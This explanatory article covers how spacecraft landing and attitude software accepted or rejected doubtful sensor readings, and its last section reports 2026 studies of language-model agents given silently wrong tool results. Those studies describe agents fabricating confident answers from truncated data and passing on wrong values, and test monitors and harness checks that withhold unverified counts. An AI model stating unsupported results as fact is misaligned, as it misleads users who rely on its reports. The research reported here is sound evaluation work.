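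Unlike the altitude tests, the echo test shows which value is likely to be wrong. A negative altitude can come from a wrong range or a wrong attitude. But a radar facing the sky can't receive steady echoes from the ground, so if the estimated attitude has it facing the sky, such echoes suggest that the attitude is wrong. An echo alone wouldn't prove this, since Phoenix's engineers found that a radar could mistake a falling heat shield for the ground. Four beams with consistent ranges of several kilometres, all shortening as the lander descends, would be much stronger evidence.

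### What the lander would have done without its altitude

A sanity check that replaced any negative altitude with zero would not have saved Schiaparelli. Programmers often use such checks to keep impossible numbers out of later calculations, but zero is below the limit for releasing the parachute, so the lander would have separated at the same moment.

With the altitude set to zero, the engines would have kept firing beyond the three-second minimum. The energy per kilogram would have been purely kinetic, 3,200 joules at 80 metres a second, far above the 7.4 joules estimated earlier for the shutdown threshold. If the engines had somehow slowed the lander despite its wrong attitude, the energy would have fallen below the threshold at about 3.8 metres a second, and they would have stopped with the lander still kilometres above the ground.

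If Schiaparelli had stayed on its parachute until the planned time, it would still have failed, but closer to the surface. At a range of 1.2 km, the software would have computed an altitude of about −1.16 km. At a speed of 80 metres a second, the computed energy would still have been about −1,090 joules per kilogram, low enough for the software to stop the engines as soon as the minimum firing time ended. The lander would probably have hit the ground at more than 100 metres a second.

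Discarding the radar would have been no better. JPL found that Mars Polar Lander's software had a rule that could wrongly reject the radar if its velocity reading disagreed with the velocity calculated from the IMU, and the lander would then attempt to land without it. The board considered a successful landing without radar extremely unlikely. It also thought such a rejection was unlikely, since the IMU would have to perform far outside its specification, but it recommended correcting the rule for the 2001 lander.

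The two projects responded in opposite ways to similar disagreements between the radar and the IMU. Mars Polar Lander could reject the radar and rely on the IMU, while Schiaparelli accepted the radar and kept using the IMU's attitude estimate. Either rule would have destroyed Schiaparelli, because both left the wrong attitude in use.

Schiaparelli had time for a better response, because waiting was safe as long as it hung from its parachute well above 1.2 km. Its radar was providing usable ranges by 14:46:28, almost a minute before it would have reached that height. Mars Polar Lander had only 50 milliseconds to respond to a real touchdown, but Schiaparelli's software ran 100 times a second and could have compared thousands of readings before it had to release the parachute.

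### Using the radar to find which way was down

In Recommendation 06, Tolker-Nielsen says that the landing software should cope with any motion during the parachute opening and have modes for landing with degraded information. He suggests the radar or additional sensors as a source of information, and for Schiaparelli he proposes using the radar to determine the attitude "in two axis with respect to vertical".

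The method uses the differences between radar beams. Imagine two beams that lean 20 degrees to either side of the lander's long axis. Over flat ground, a lander that hangs straight measures the same range along both. If it tilts, one range becomes longer and the other shorter, and the tilt follows from the two ranges:

tan(tilt) = (long range − short range) / ((long range + short range) × tan(20°))

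At a height of 3,800 metres and a tilt of 5 degrees, the ranges would be 4,193 and 3,934 metres. The formula gives 259 / (8,127 × 0.364) = 0.0876, which is the tangent of 5 degrees. A second pair of beams, set at right angles to the first, gives the tilt in the other direction. (The 20-degree angle is only an illustration, and Schiaparelli's four beams had a different arrangement, but the principle is the same.)

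From these two tilts, the software can calculate which way is down, but not the lander's heading (how far it has turned about the vertical), because flat ground looks the same to the radar from every heading. Heading matters little for a soft landing. The radar also measured the lander's velocity relative to the ground along the lander's own axes, so the software could have braked against that motion without the heading.

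Software using this fallback would keep the radar range, discard the old attitude and calculate the tilt from several sets of beam readings. It would then use the new tilt to compute the altitude and reset the attitude estimate. From that point, the working gyroscope could update the attitude normally.

Aboudan and colleagues' reconstruction gives good reason to think the radar data were sufficient. They calculated tilts of about 20 and 4.9 degrees from measurements made 18 and 8 seconds before the software forced the radar into the state estimate. But they worked after the crash, with time to examine the data, and onboard software would have had to calculate the tilts unaided. Sloping ground would also have added an error, since a radar can't distinguish a 3-degree slope from a 3-degree tilt.

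A 3-degree error is harmless compared with one of 165 degrees. The larger uncertainty is whether the rest of the landing would have worked. BBC's *Schiaparelli* reports that the inquiry believed a safe landing was still possible with other checks in place. The board's own wording is more cautious, and the board made clear that the checks would also have needed back-up modes, which did not exist. The lander had also never demonstrated its full engine burn or its final drop.

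For the next mission, Martella studied whether a lander could reset its attitude after a similar saturation. The lander would discard the attitude it had tracked since leaving its mother ship and calculate a new one by a completely different method.

### Ignoring the gyroscope while the parachute opens

All the checks described so far detect the error after it has entered the attitude estimate. Recommendation 12, written for the next ExoMars lander, includes the option of having the software ignore the IMU's input while the parachute opens, which would keep the error out.

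One version would ignore the saturated gyroscope axis only while the flag was up, holding the angle about that axis at its last value instead of adding 187.5 degrees a second. The software would miss the lander's real movement during that second, but the lander was swinging back and forth, so the movement would largely cancel out. For the smooth swing described earlier, about 12 degrees to either side, the error would be at most about 24 degrees, from one extreme to the other. With that error, the software would have converted a range of 3.8 km to an altitude of about 3.5 km. The steering error would have been more serious, but far easier to correct with the radar than an estimate that the lander was upside down.

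Another version would ignore sideways rotation from the moment the mortar fired until the swinging had died down. Before the parachute opened, the lander's axis was about 6.5 degrees from its direction of travel, and a steady parachute would have pulled it roughly into line. The missed rotation might have been only several degrees, plus any real change of direction during the pause. The software would still have to track the lander's slow spin about its long axis. At 12 degrees a second, five seconds of untracked spin would add up to 60 degrees, and the software would then assign later sideways movements to the wrong direction.

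Unlike the rule on Schiaparelli, neither version depends on knowing how long the flag lasts. This makes both safer than shortening the flag to 15 milliseconds, although the investigators thought a shorter flag alone would probably have saved the lander. However, the software would miss a real and lasting turn during the pause, for instance if a damaged parachute flipped the lander over, so an engineer who adopted the rule would still want a later attitude check.

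Recommendation 12 also includes using the correct saturation threshold and making full use of the two IMUs planned for the next lander. When one unit saturates, the other helps only if it differs in a useful way, such as having a wider range.

### Phoenix and InSight

Phoenix was largely the 2001 lander, whose engineers had already corrected the touchdown code. David Spencer, the deputy project manager, says in Computerworld's *Back to Mars* that the Phoenix team repeated all the touchdown-sensor testing.

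Phoenix's landing on 25 May 2008 tested the correction. If its legs behaved as the 2001 lander's had in the vacuum chamber, they sent at least one false touchdown signal during the descent, and the engines kept running anyway. Mission control announced "touchdown signal detected" when the lander reached the ground (PBS, 2008).

Phoenix's engineers applied a similar remedy to the radar, which could mistake the discarded heat shield for the ground. According to *Phoenix Mars Lander*, they changed the algorithm and left 70 seconds between releasing the shield and using the radar for measurements. Like ignoring the leg sensors above 40 metres, this delay keeps the lander from using a sensor until a known source of false signals has gone. However, it also leaves the lander less time to correct its position and speed once the measurements begin.

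Phoenix's success is little evidence of how well the lander would have handled other faults. Goldstein, the project manager, told PBS that the team had rehearsed all the problems "and none of them occurred". InSight, a lander closely related to Phoenix, landed in November 2018. Its legs also unfolded during the parachute descent, so its landing is further evidence that the touchdown fault was gone, but it doesn't show which correction the software used.

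### The Rosalind Franklin lander

Schiaparelli's successor, a joint lander with Russia, has changed more. When Tolker-Nielsen reviewed it in 2017, it was to use the same radar design as Schiaparelli, but a different IMU and two parachutes. The board found that its recommendations largely agreed with the plans ESA and the contractors had already drawn up.

That lander never flew. ESA's member states ended their cooperation with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and news.at's *Studie liefert wichtige Hinweise für bevorstehende Mars-Mission* reports that Airbus is building a European platform to replace the Russian one. The rover, Rosalind Franklin, is due to launch on a Falcon Heavy rocket in 2028 and land in 2030.

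Sur in English's *From Almeria to Mars* reports that by September 2026 the new landing legs were in their final qualification tests, and the manufacturer, Sener, expected to deliver the flight units in the last quarter of the year. ESA's *Martian legs inspection* says the legs will join the spacecraft in Stevenage, England, in 2027. On Mars, they are to unfold in less than a second, after the front shield falls away less than a kilometre above the ground.

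Unfolding the legs quickly and close to the surface creates conditions similar to those that produced Mars Polar Lander's false signals. If the new lander has contact sensors in its legs, its software will have to ignore any pulses from the unfolding, with less time between unfolding and touchdown than Mars Polar Lander had. The legs' speed alone is no reason to expect the same fault, because software that clears its touchdown flag can tolerate such pulses.

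Speroni (2026), in *ESA*, describes a test that used a full-scale model to see how the platform separates from its back shell. On Mars, this will happen less than a kilometre up, at about 125 kilometres an hour. The lander will then check its altitude and speed again before starting its engines.

A second check at that point could catch a fault that arises during separation, but it comes too late to keep the lander on its parachute. It would also miss an attitude error if the software recalculated the altitude with the same attitude estimate, because the result would be the same wrong altitude. Calculating the tilt from radar data, independently of that estimate, would avoid this.

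The 2026 accounts of the new lander describe its legs, separation tests and engines, but not how its software handles a saturated IMU. So it is unclear whether the lander ignores its gyroscopes while the parachutes open, as Recommendation 12 suggested, or can recover its attitude from the radar.

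## Hakuto-R and Hitomi: correct readings rejected by a check

The checks proposed for Schiaparelli would all have rejected a wrong value, but a check can also reject a correct one. This contributed to the loss of two Japanese spacecraft. Hakuto-R Mission 1 was a lander that the Tokyo company ispace tried to put on the Moon in April 2023, and Hitomi was an X-ray observatory that the space agency JAXA lost in March 2016. In both cases, the software rejected readings from a properly working sensor because they disagreed with its own estimate, and it kept the estimate.

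### Hakuto-R at the crater rim

Hakuto-R measured its height with a laser rangefinder, which times the reflection of a laser pulse from the ground. Its software also calculated a second altitude from an IMU. The lander began its descent from about 100 km up at 00:40 Japanese time on 26 April. According to SpaceNews's report on the company's briefing, the two altitudes agreed at first. When the lander crossed the rim of Atlas, the crater where it was due to land, the ground dropped away and the measured altitude rose by about 3 km.

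The software had a filter that rejected any measured altitude too far from the estimate. ispace (2023) found that the software classified the sudden rise in measured altitude as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on. The rest of the landing sequence worked well. By the scheduled landing time of about 1:43, the lander was upright and descending at less than 1 metre a second, but it was about 5 km above the surface when its estimated altitude was zero.

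At that speed it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the ground. It kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, then fell. With lunar gravity at 1.62 metres per second squared, a fall of 5 km takes about 79 seconds and ends at about 127 metres a second, which fits the company's estimate of more than 100. (Quartz gives two minutes of free fall, but a fall that long would have to start nearly 12 km up.)

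The rim explains only about 3 km of the 5 km error, and ispace does not account for the rest. One possible cause is drift in the altitude calculated from the IMU, since the software had stopped using the rangefinder to correct it.

Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, told reporters that the filter was there "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". But the software had no way to return to using the rangefinder, which continued to give the correct altitude. It also did not respond to the lack of ground contact when its altitude estimate reached zero. A check for contact could have exposed the error, though the lander might by then have had too little fuel to descend another 5 km.

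### A landing site missing from the simulations

The filter would have been much safer at the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. ispace moved the landing to Atlas, a crater more than 50 miles (80 km) wide, after completing the critical design review in February 2021. Ujiie said the move was meant "to maximize the benefit of the mission" for the company and the customers with equipment on board.

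Accounts differ on how late the company changed the landing site. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, says it chose the new site a month before the December 2022 launch, while Quartz says only that the change came months before. Either way, the company had already settled the design, and it names the late change as a major contributing factor in the crash.

ispace had run many landing simulations, but says they did not adequately include the terrain along the route. Ujiie was blunter, according to Dunn, in *Crash of private Japanese moon lander blamed on software, last-minute location switch*: the simulations did not include the terrain of the new site at all. A simulated descent across the rim would probably have triggered the filter on the first run, since the real one did so with every sensor working. The American company Draper had developed the software, but ispace accepted the blame because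 it had set the requirements. As with the two Mars landers, the specification left out something that was certain to happen in flight.

Ujiie said in an interview reported in Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* that the company modified the software and chose the approach path carefully for its next attempt. That lander also crashed, in June 2025, and ispace (2025) concluded that this time the rangefinder was at fault. So in 2023 the engineers had been right to worry about a faulty rangefinder, and simply removing the filter would have been a poor correction. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2*, a more robust landing system and further testing will add about $10 million to the company's costs.

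### Hitomi's imaginary rotation

Hitomi orbited the Earth at about 575 km and had to point its telescopes precisely. Its gyroscopes measured rotation, and its star tracker measured attitude directly, using a camera to recognise star patterns. The software combined their readings with a *Kalman filter*, a standard method that corrects a running estimate with new measurements, weighting each by how reliable it is.

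The filter also estimated the gyroscopes' *bias*, the small rate of turn that they report even when the craft is still:

estimated rotation = gyroscope reading − estimated bias

If the estimated bias is too large, a motionless satellite appears to be turning. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs how this happened, partly from simulations because the satellite was out of contact at the time. Times are Japan Standard Time on 26 March.

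| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:22 | Hitomi finishes turning towards a new target, with the Earth blocking the star tracker's view |
| 04:10 | The star tracker locks on to stars, and the Kalman filter restarts with a temporarily high bias |
| Soon after | The star tracker loses its lock, and the bias stays at 21.7 degrees an hour |
| 04:14 | The star tracker locks on again, but the software rejects its readings |
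| 05:49 | A ground station receives data showing a wrong attitude and low power |
| 10:04 | The last data arrive |
| About 10:06 to 10:10 | The satellite switches to thrusters |
| About 10:37 | The satellite breaks up |

A high bias was normal after a restart. JAXA had given new measurements a large weight at that point so that the estimate would settle quickly and astronomers could start observing sooner. Previously, the star tracker had kept supplying readings and the bias had soon fallen. This time the readings stopped while the bias was still high. The software then used the satellite's reaction wheels, flywheels that turn the craft as they change speed, to stop a rotation that did not exist. This set Hitomi turning at about 22 degrees an hour.

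When the star tracker recovered, one accepted reading could have begun to correct the estimated attitude, but the software rejected any reading that differed from the estimate by more than 1 degree. At 21.7 degrees an hour, the difference reaches 1 degree in 2 minutes 46 seconds. By 04:14, four minutes after the restart, it could have been as much as 1.4 degrees. It kept growing, so the software continued to reject correct readings for nearly six hours.

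JAXA's engineers set the threshold because star trackers occasionally produce noisy readings and an estimate from the gyroscopes usually stays accurate for some time without them. The engineers also expected ground operators to deal with a prolonged disagreement. With a limit of 2 degrees, the spacecraft would have accepted the readings at 04:14, but not if the gap in readings had lasted six minutes.

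### The unused sun sensor

Hitomi also carried a sun sensor that could have exposed the false attitude. It measured the Sun's direction reliably only within 20 degrees, but ordinary observations could put the Sun up to 30 degrees off. Using the sensor to trigger safe mode might therefore have interrupted good observations. To avoid this, JAXA had the software calculate the Sun's direction from its attitude estimate instead. That check could not find an error in the estimate, because both values it compared came from the estimate.

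JAXA also considered having Hitomi switch to a protective mode when the Sun was more than 41 degrees off, but did not adopt this. Hitomi started at most 30 degrees from the Sun, so it would have reached that limit after turning at most 71 degrees, 30 to the Sun and 41 past it. At 22 degrees an hour this takes a little over three hours, so the switch would have come before 07:30, more than two and a half hours before the thrusters fired.

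Nobody on the ground noticed either. The engineers had decided against an automatic alarm for rejected star-tracker readings and left operators to watch a count of them, but the operators did not get clear instructions to do so. Stations in Spain and Australia received data from the turning satellite at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52, but JAXA used those contacts only to measure the orbit, not to monitor the satellite's condition.

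Meanwhile the reaction wheels were nearing their limit. Magnetic coils normally slowed the wheels by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but this works only if the software's attitude estimate is correct. When the wheels reached their limit, the software switched to a safe mode that used thrusters to stop the spacecraft's rotation and the sun sensor to find the Sun.

That mode should have saved Hitomi, but its thruster settings were wrong. Operators had uploaded new settings on 28 February because extending a long telescope support had changed the satellite's balance. An employee of the support company, doing this task for the first time and without a manual, had not converted some negative numbers to positive ones. The company never ran the new settings through its simulator, and JAXA did not confirm that it had. As a result, the thrusters sped up the spin until the solar panels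 broke off.

The rejected readings therefore started the accident but did not make the loss inevitable. JAXA expected that, with correct thruster settings, the satellite would have faced the Sun and waited for commands. An earlier warning from a suitable sun sensor would also have avoided the bad settings, because the software would first have entered a safe mode that used the reaction wheels.

### One limit on altitude jumps

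Hakuto-R's filter closely resembled the limit on altitude jumps that Tolker-Nielsen recommends in Recommendation 05. Both treat a large jump as a fault, but the filter compared each measured altitude with the estimate, while the proposed check compares altitudes a moment apart.

The next table applies one rule to both landers. The rule rejects any altitude that differs from the expected one by more than a fixed limit. The table assumes that the expected altitude was roughly right before the jump. The middle case is the quarter-second saturation discussed earlier.

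| Limit | Schiaparelli: 7.5 km too low | Shorter saturation: 1.2 km too low | Hakuto-R: correct, but 3 km higher than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | Rejects a false value | Rejects a false value | Rejects a true value |
| 2 km | Rejects a false value | Accepts a false value | Rejects a true value |
| 5 km | Rejects a false value | Accepts a false value | Accepts a true value |
| 10 km | Accepts a false value | Accepts a false value | Accepts a true value |

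Under the rule with a 1 km limit, Schiaparelli would have had a chance of landing if it had a fallback mode, but Hakuto-R would still have crashed, as it did with its own filter. A 5 km limit handles both real cases, but only someone who had seen both crashes would have reason to choose it, and it misses the smaller error.

It is also unclear whether a limit on the change per second would have accepted Hakuto-R's correct readings, because ispace does not say how quickly the measured altitude rose. If the rise took ten seconds, it averaged 300 metres a second, which a limit of 1 km a second would have allowed but a limit of 200 metres a second would not. The direction of the change does not show whether a reading is wrong either. Hakuto-R's measured altitude rose as it flew into the crater, but a lander flying out over the same rim would correctly measure a drop of about 3 km.

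### False acceptance and false rejection

A check makes a *false acceptance* when it accepts a wrong value, and a *false rejection* when it rejects a correct one. Let *D* be the difference between a reading and the expected value, and suppose the software rejects the reading when *D* exceeds a limit *T* in either direction. Even with a perfect sensor, *D* is rarely zero, because the expected value contains errors.

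Suppose that with a working sensor *D* follows a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. With a faulty sensor it follows the same curve, centred on an error *m*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations from its centre, then:

chance of false rejection = 2 × Φ(−*T*/σ)

chance of false acceptance ≈ Φ((*T* − *m*)/σ)

As *T* increases, false rejections become rarer and false acceptances more common. The table uses invented values of σ = 0.5 km and *m* = 2 km. Its last column assumes one decisive comparison per landing, a faulty sensor in 1% of landings, and a crash after either mistake.

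| Limit *T* | False rejection | False acceptance | Landings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 32% | 0.1% | 31% |
| 1 km | 4.6% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 1.5 km | 0.27% | 16% | 0.43% |
| 2 km | 0.006% | 50% | 0.51% |

The best limit here is about 1.65 km, and about one landing in 300 still fails with it. The limit is fairly loose because working sensors are 99 times as common as faulty ones. If 10% of sensors were faulty, the best limit would be about 1.35 km.

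These results also depend on σ, which an engineer must estimate from the terrain and the expected errors. A limit of 1.5 km would suit the plain in this example. But if the ground drops by 3 km and the expected altitude doesn't account for this, the bell curve for a working sensor is centred on 3 km, and the same limit rejects 99.9% of correct readings. Changing Hakuto-R's landing site had this effect on its filter.

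*AI-Enabled Crater-Based Navigation for Lunar Mapping* (2025) measures the trade-off in a related system, a program that works out a spacecraft's position and attitude by matching craters in camera images to a catalogue. The program can withhold an answer if too few craters match. Requiring more matches reduced the average error but left more images without an answer. With a minimum of six, the program still returned a result for just over half of the test cases. A mapping satellite can perhaps wait for a better image, but a lander that gets no answer needs another way to descend.

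### Better evidence instead of a different limit

More accurate expectations reduce both kinds of mistake at once. If σ in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.25 km, a limit of 1 km keeps both error rates below 0.01%. An elevation map on board Hakuto-R could have accounted for the rim in the expected altitude, and the filter would then probably have accepted the rangefinder's readings. Mehta notes that ispace's simulations used real terrain data, so suitable data existed for at least some of the Moon.

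A third source of information helps in a different way, because the software can reject whichever source disagrees with the other two. If each source is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, two sources disagree about 2% of the time and the software has to guess. At least two out of three are wrong only about 0.03% of the time:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

This calculation fails if the sources share a cause of error. On Schiaparelli, for example, a third altitude calculated with the same attitude estimate would have added little evidence.

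On the Moon, a camera could be the third source. In *Design of a Visual Pose Estimation Algorithm for Moon Landing*, Süslü, Kuran and Söken (2025) propose using known craters to correct the drift of inertial sensors, which would give both position and attitude without a rangefinder. They tested only the calculation, in simulations that skipped finding and identifying the craters. Image-based navigation worked in flight in January 2024, when Japan's SLIM lander used its cameras to estimate its position as it descended (JAXA, 2024).

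A lander may not need another sensor if its software can test which of two sources is wrong. After Hakuto-R crossed the crater rim, for instance, its software could have compared the next few seconds of rangefinder readings with the lander's descent rate. Readings that jumped once and then fell at that rate would suggest a drop in the ground, while readings that froze or scattered would suggest a broken sensor. This test would miss a fault that added a constant error to every reading, and it would work best over the fairly level crater floor.

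Hitomi could have tested its attitude estimate more simply by checking the power from its solar panels. If the estimate was right, the panels faced the Sun and should have produced full power in daylight. By 05:49 they were producing less, which was evidence against the estimate rather than the star tracker, although a damaged panel could have had the same effect. After the accident, JAXA told its other projects to use measurements such as sun-sensor output and generated power to detect a wrong attitude when star-tracker data are unavailable.

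JAXA also ruled that software should not reject a star tracker for long periods. A time limit would probably have worked on Hitomi, because the star tracker measured attitude directly and the software could have used that measurement to reset its estimate. Schiaparelli had a time limit on rejecting its radar, but this was not enough to save it, because the software kept its wrong attitude estimate when it accepted the radar.

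## Experiments on AI agents that receive wrong tool results

The software on all four spacecraft followed fixed rules for handling a doubtful reading. A language-model agent can choose to question a tool result that doesn't fit its task, request it again or tell the user that something looks wrong. In 2024, Sun and colleagues tested whether models do this, using a deliberately faulty calculator and a robot-planning task. The models often accepted wrong outputs that came without an error message. Kraishan (2026) notes in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that a short warning helped the models in those tests.

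In the 2024 tests, a model had to accept or reject a single output. Four preprints from autumn 2026, including Kraishan's, report tests of agents in the middle of longer tasks. Other researchers have had little time to check these results. The papers differ in their tasks, models and definitions, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

### Whether agents notice a wrong value

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks from an existing benchmark, in which agents use simulated services such as file systems, travel booking and share trading. Most trials included one fault. In some, the agent received an error message because a call had timed out, a tool had disappeared or a parameter had a new name. In others, the call succeeded but the test program altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

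A separate model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem. This model was not told which trials contained a fault. Its judgments matched a human reader's on 86% of the 92 trials that both coded.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
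| A correct value | 306 | 26.8% |

The rates for the three faults with error messages were nearly identical, between 91.2 and 91.6%, although the faults required quite different responses. This suggests that the agents were reacting to the message itself. To catch an altered value, the agents had to compare it with something else, such as the size of a fuel tank or a longer version of the same list earlier in the task.

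The 26.8% in the last row is a false-rejection rate, and it limits how useful an agent's objections are. If 100 of 1,000 tool results were silently wrong, an agent with these rates would object to 59 of the wrong results and 241 of the correct ones. Only about one objection in five would point to a real error.

Kraishan also compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act, each with an ordinary model from the same family. The reasoning models treated faulty results as problems 9.3 percentage points less often. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but recovered about as often as the ordinary models. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and only one family, Qwen, showed a clear difference in both respects.

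In 480 of the 1,920 trials, all with one pair of models, Kraishan added a line asking the agent for a brief check after every tool call. Detection of altered values barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. The warning in the 2024 tests may have worked better because those models had only one output to judge, while these agents also had a plan to carry out.

Altered values had little effect on the final state of the simulated services. Runs with altered values ended in the same state as a separate fault-free run in 60.4% of trials, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs of the same task. However, this comparison does not detect a wrong value that the agent only reads and passes on to the user. The judge also could not detect suspicions that the agent never wrote down. None of the six models was among the strongest available in autumn 2026.

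### Confident answers from incomplete data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* grades the final answer a user would receive. Its agents worked on 30 tasks with real files, small databases and a local web server, and the test program introduced nine types of fault. Another model compared each answer with the known correct one. It graded an answer as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result, and as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact.

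| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |

These figures cover 2,100 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so a model that often answers correctly may still fabricate when it fails.

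Incomplete data caused the most fabrication. When a tool returned a shortened but plausible result, 38.3% of runs ended with a confident wrong answer, compared with 15.3% when the operating system refused access to a file. In one run, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half the rows. "Fabrication" is slightly misleading here, since the agent correctly added up the rows it received. The true rate for shortened data is probably above 38.3%, because the fault left the tool's output unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

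A further experiment tested the effect of a response's content separately from the type of fault. For the same tool call, the fabrication rate was 35.2% when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a statement that the data were unavailable.

In 554 of the 609 runs with shortened or malformed data, the agents repeated the faulty call at most once. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating it would have helped, and in this test the fault persisted on every later call.

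Telling the agents never to invent a value reduced the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but on shortened data the rate went from 38% to 40%; an agent can't report that data are missing if it treats them as complete.

Removing the agents' written reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%. This does not necessarily conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice less, because Kraishan compared two versions of a model, while the agents here were the same with and without written reasoning. Written reasoning may give an agent a chance to question its data even if training a model to reason at length does not make it more suspicious.

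Having a stronger model monitor the agent worked better than instructions. The monitor was paired with ordinary code that checked whether the values in an answer appeared in the tool outputs and recalculated simple totals. Correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. On shortened data, though, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor started work after an error appeared, and a shortened result contains no error, so the monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. The code checks also missed the problem, because a total calculated from half the rows is correct for the rows the agent received.

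### Why fetching the value again was not enough

*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on nine real e-commerce workflows, such as recommending products or summarising a live sales broadcast. The agent starts partway through a task, with a recorded history of earlier tool calls. Depending on the version, one value in that history is correct, wrong but plausible, or missing with a visible error. In all three versions, repeating the original call returns the correct value, so the agent has a reliable way to recover.

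The ten models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They completed 72 to 83% of the tasks when the tool returned a correct value, 51 to 56% when it returned a visible error, and 28 to 40% when it returned a wrong value with no sign of an error. The agents noticed the wrong value in 21 to 34% of runs. This is lower than Kraishan's figure partly because the definition of noticing is stricter, requiring the agent to identify a problem and act on it.

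In one case, the test program changed the category of an article in a user's reading history from finance and stocks to pets and cats. The model GLM-5.2 then looked at summaries of the user's videos, which were about comedy, daily life and public speaking. The summaries contained nothing about pets, but the model took the absence of finance videos as confirmation of the false category and recommended keywords for cat food and litter.

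Agents noticed 34% of the altered numbers but only 10% of category errors like this one, in which a category had become too broad or too narrow. A category can look wrong only in context, and "pets" is an ordinary interest on its own.

When a tool silently returned a wrong value, agents repeated the call in fewer than one run in ten. Of the 147 repeated calls, 87 returned the correct value. The other 60 returned something else, perhaps because the agents had changed the request. When agents noticed a problem, they completed 65.5% of tasks if they fetched the value again and 38.7% if they didn't. Some of that gap may come from easier tasks or stronger models, since the agents chose when to repeat a call.

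An agent could fail even with the correct value. In one run, a model detected that a request had failed, fetched the correct start and end times for a broadcast and used them to download the comments. It then replaced those times with a ten-minute window of its own and chose the wrong comment as the final one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a step called State Checker, which prompts the model to consider whether each tool result is trustworthy before using it. Three models used this step when repeating tasks from a set of 81. All three detected more errors and refetched values more often, and GLM-5.2's refetching rate more than tripled. Final success improved only modestly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8.

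State Checker changed the agents' behaviour more than Kraishan's extra line did. It requires a separate step before the agent uses each result, and that step may be harder to skip than a general instruction, but the models and tasks also differed.

The success rates in this test are probably too low. In a sample of 100 runs, the model that graded the answers accepted 69, while a majority of human readers accepted 89. The same strict grading applied to runs with correct, missing and wrong values, so the large differences in success between these groups are more reliable than the rates themselves.

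### A check based on counting

In the remaining preprint, the harness makes the decision instead of the model. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) presents a system called SilentGuard, which relies on *invariants*, relationships that must hold if a tool works correctly.

Their main test asks how many of the 400 records in a catalogue meet two or three conditions. The tool returns only a number, so the agent can't inspect the records. The check is simple: the records that meet an extra condition and those that don't must add up to the total without that condition. If *N* is the number of matching records:

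*N*(A and B) + *N*(A and not B) = *N*(A)

Suppose 120 records passed quality control, 45 of them from tumours. The agent asks for the tumour records that passed, but the service doesn't apply the tumour filter. The table uses these invented numbers.

| Request | Working service | Service that ignores the tumour filter |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, from a tumour | 45 | 120 |
| Passed, not from a tumour | 75 | 120 |
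| Sum of the two | 120 | 240 |
| All that passed | 120 | 120 |

The answer of 120 looks plausible by itself, but the extra requests show that it is wrong, because 240 doesn't equal 120. The harness sends these requests without involving the model and tests each condition in turn, so a question with three conditions needs six extra requests.

If the check fails, the harness tries once more. After a second failure, it removes the count from the response and notifies the agent that the value could not be verified. The agent may try a different request, but the harness accepts only a count that has passed the check. If the agent twice submits a number that has not passed, the harness ends the task with the answer that the count cannot be determined.

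The check can't catch every wrong count. Suppose five of the 120 records are marked "tumour margin" and the service counts them as "tumour". It would return 50 for tumours and 70 for everything else, which still add up to 120.

The check can also reject a correct count. If five of the 120 records have no tissue type and the service leaves them out of both groups, the correct answers of 45 and 70 add up to only 115. Correct counts would also fail the check if the total changed between two requests. The counts added up to the total in all 25 requests that Dip and colleagues tried on live services, but this is a small sample.

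### From a warning to a withheld value

Dip and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, with six types of silent fault. They used the count identity in several ways. A harness could attach a warning to the failed count, attach the warning and tell the model it could answer "cannot be determined", or withhold the count.

| What the harness did | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct when there was no fault |
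|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warned, and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The warning alone had almost no effect, although the agents noticed it. With an earlier version of the warning, they still reported the doubtful number in 64.4% of the runs where it appeared, much as Schiaparelli's software used the radar after a failed check. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

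Agents gave far fewer wrong answers when they were allowed to give no number, which suggests that many had been answering because they thought the task required it. Even with that permission, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. When the harness withheld the count, no model gave more than 4% wrong answers.

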